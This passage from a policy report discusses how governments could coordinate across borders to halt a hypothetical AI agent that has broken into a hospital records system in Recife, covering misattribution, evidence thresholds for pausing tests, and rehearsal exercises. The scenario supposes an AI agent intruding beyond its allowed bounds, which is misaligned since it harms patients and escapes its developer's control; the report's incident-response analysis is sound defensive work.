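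A joint response can also spread a mistake. Brazil might first blame the innocent owner of the stolen cloud account, or the Dutch government, and allies who trusted Brazil might repeat the accusation. Attackers planted clues pointing to North Korea in the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. A wrong accusation could also lead to retaliation. Responders can limit the danger by leaving blame out of their early messages. Britain and the United States did not jointly blame North Korea for WannaCry in public until December 2017, seven months after others had contained it.

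Foreign demands to shut down a service are harder to handle, because a government could use an incident as a pretext to hurt a foreign competitor, or ask for too much out of fear. Suppose the agent in Recife would do $20 million of damage if it kept running. Stopping one test might cost the developer $50,000 in wasted computing, so it is worth doing if there is more than a 0.25% chance that this test is responsible. Shutting down the developer's public service for a day might cost its customers $100 million, which is more than the damage it would prevent even if the developer were certainly to blame. Countries could therefore agree to honour requests to pause a named test or account on weak evidence, and require much stronger evidence for anything wider.

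A government can still act alone on its own territory. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the social network X blocked in the country, and the company complied with the court's demands before service resumed in October. That pressure works on a company that wants Brazilian customers, but it takes weeks. Blocking the developer's chatbot in Brazil would also not affect an unreleased agent in California.

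### Plans that nobody has rehearsed

The confusion in British hospitals during WannaCry shows what happens when people use a plan for the first time in an emergency. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that response plans and checklists are not enough and that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to find their blind spots.

Governments have held a few exercises on AI. In June 2024 CISA and Microsoft ran what Microsoft calls the first tabletop exercise on AI security, in which participants talked through an imagined incident. More than 50 experts met at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, according to SecurityWeek, and officials from other governments took part. The aims were to find opportunities to share information, examine how participants would respond and identify improvements.

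According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were starting to use AI. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It is the main public result of the two exercises, but it is a set of procedures and has no data on how quickly participants reached the right person or made a decision.

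The first exercise also differed from the Recife case in that it focused on incidents that threaten an AI system, its data or other systems that depend on it. In Recife, the AI agent is the intruder, and the hospital's records system may contain no AI. The US government was still defining its approach two years after the exercise. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented NIST's work as "sketching the problem space".

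Exercises on ordinary cyberattacks offer some help. Cyber Storm IX, a large American exercise in 2024, simulated attacks on cloud systems, mainly in food and agriculture. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) lists as its first finding that cloud security depends on shared responsibilities. Responsibility is also shared in Recife, where the developer, the hosting companies and the hospital each control part of the response.

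The World Internet Conference report assesses whether a country has an emergency plan that covers AI, has arrangements between agencies, has run exercises with AI scenarios since 2024 and conducts reviews after incidents. A country could meet all these criteria without contacting a foreign government. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a research framework for such emergencies, also lists its lack of international coordination as a major limitation.

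A cheap test would fill part of this gap. On a Sunday night, without warning, a Brazilian official could report a fictitious AI agent to the Dutch response team, which would then have to find the developer in California and get someone to agree to stop a dummy test. The organisers would time each call and publish the results. A second round could use an open-weight model instead, so that no one in California could help.
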